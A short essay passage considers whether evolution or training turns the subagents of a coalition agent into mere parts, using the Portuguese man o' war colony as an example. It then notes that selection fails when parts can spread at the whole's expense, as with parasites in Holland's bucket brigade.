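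Another criticism is that even if an agent starts out as a coalition, evolution or training will gradually turn its subagents into mere parts. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of organisms that specialize in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing, and none of them can survive alone. Its members grow from a single embryo and share the same genes, so a member that did less work would gain no reproductive advantage over the others. If selection acts on a whole agent in this way, it can remove the conflict of interest without any bargaining. Selection works less well when parts can spread at the expense of the whole, as the parasites in Holland's bucket brigade did.
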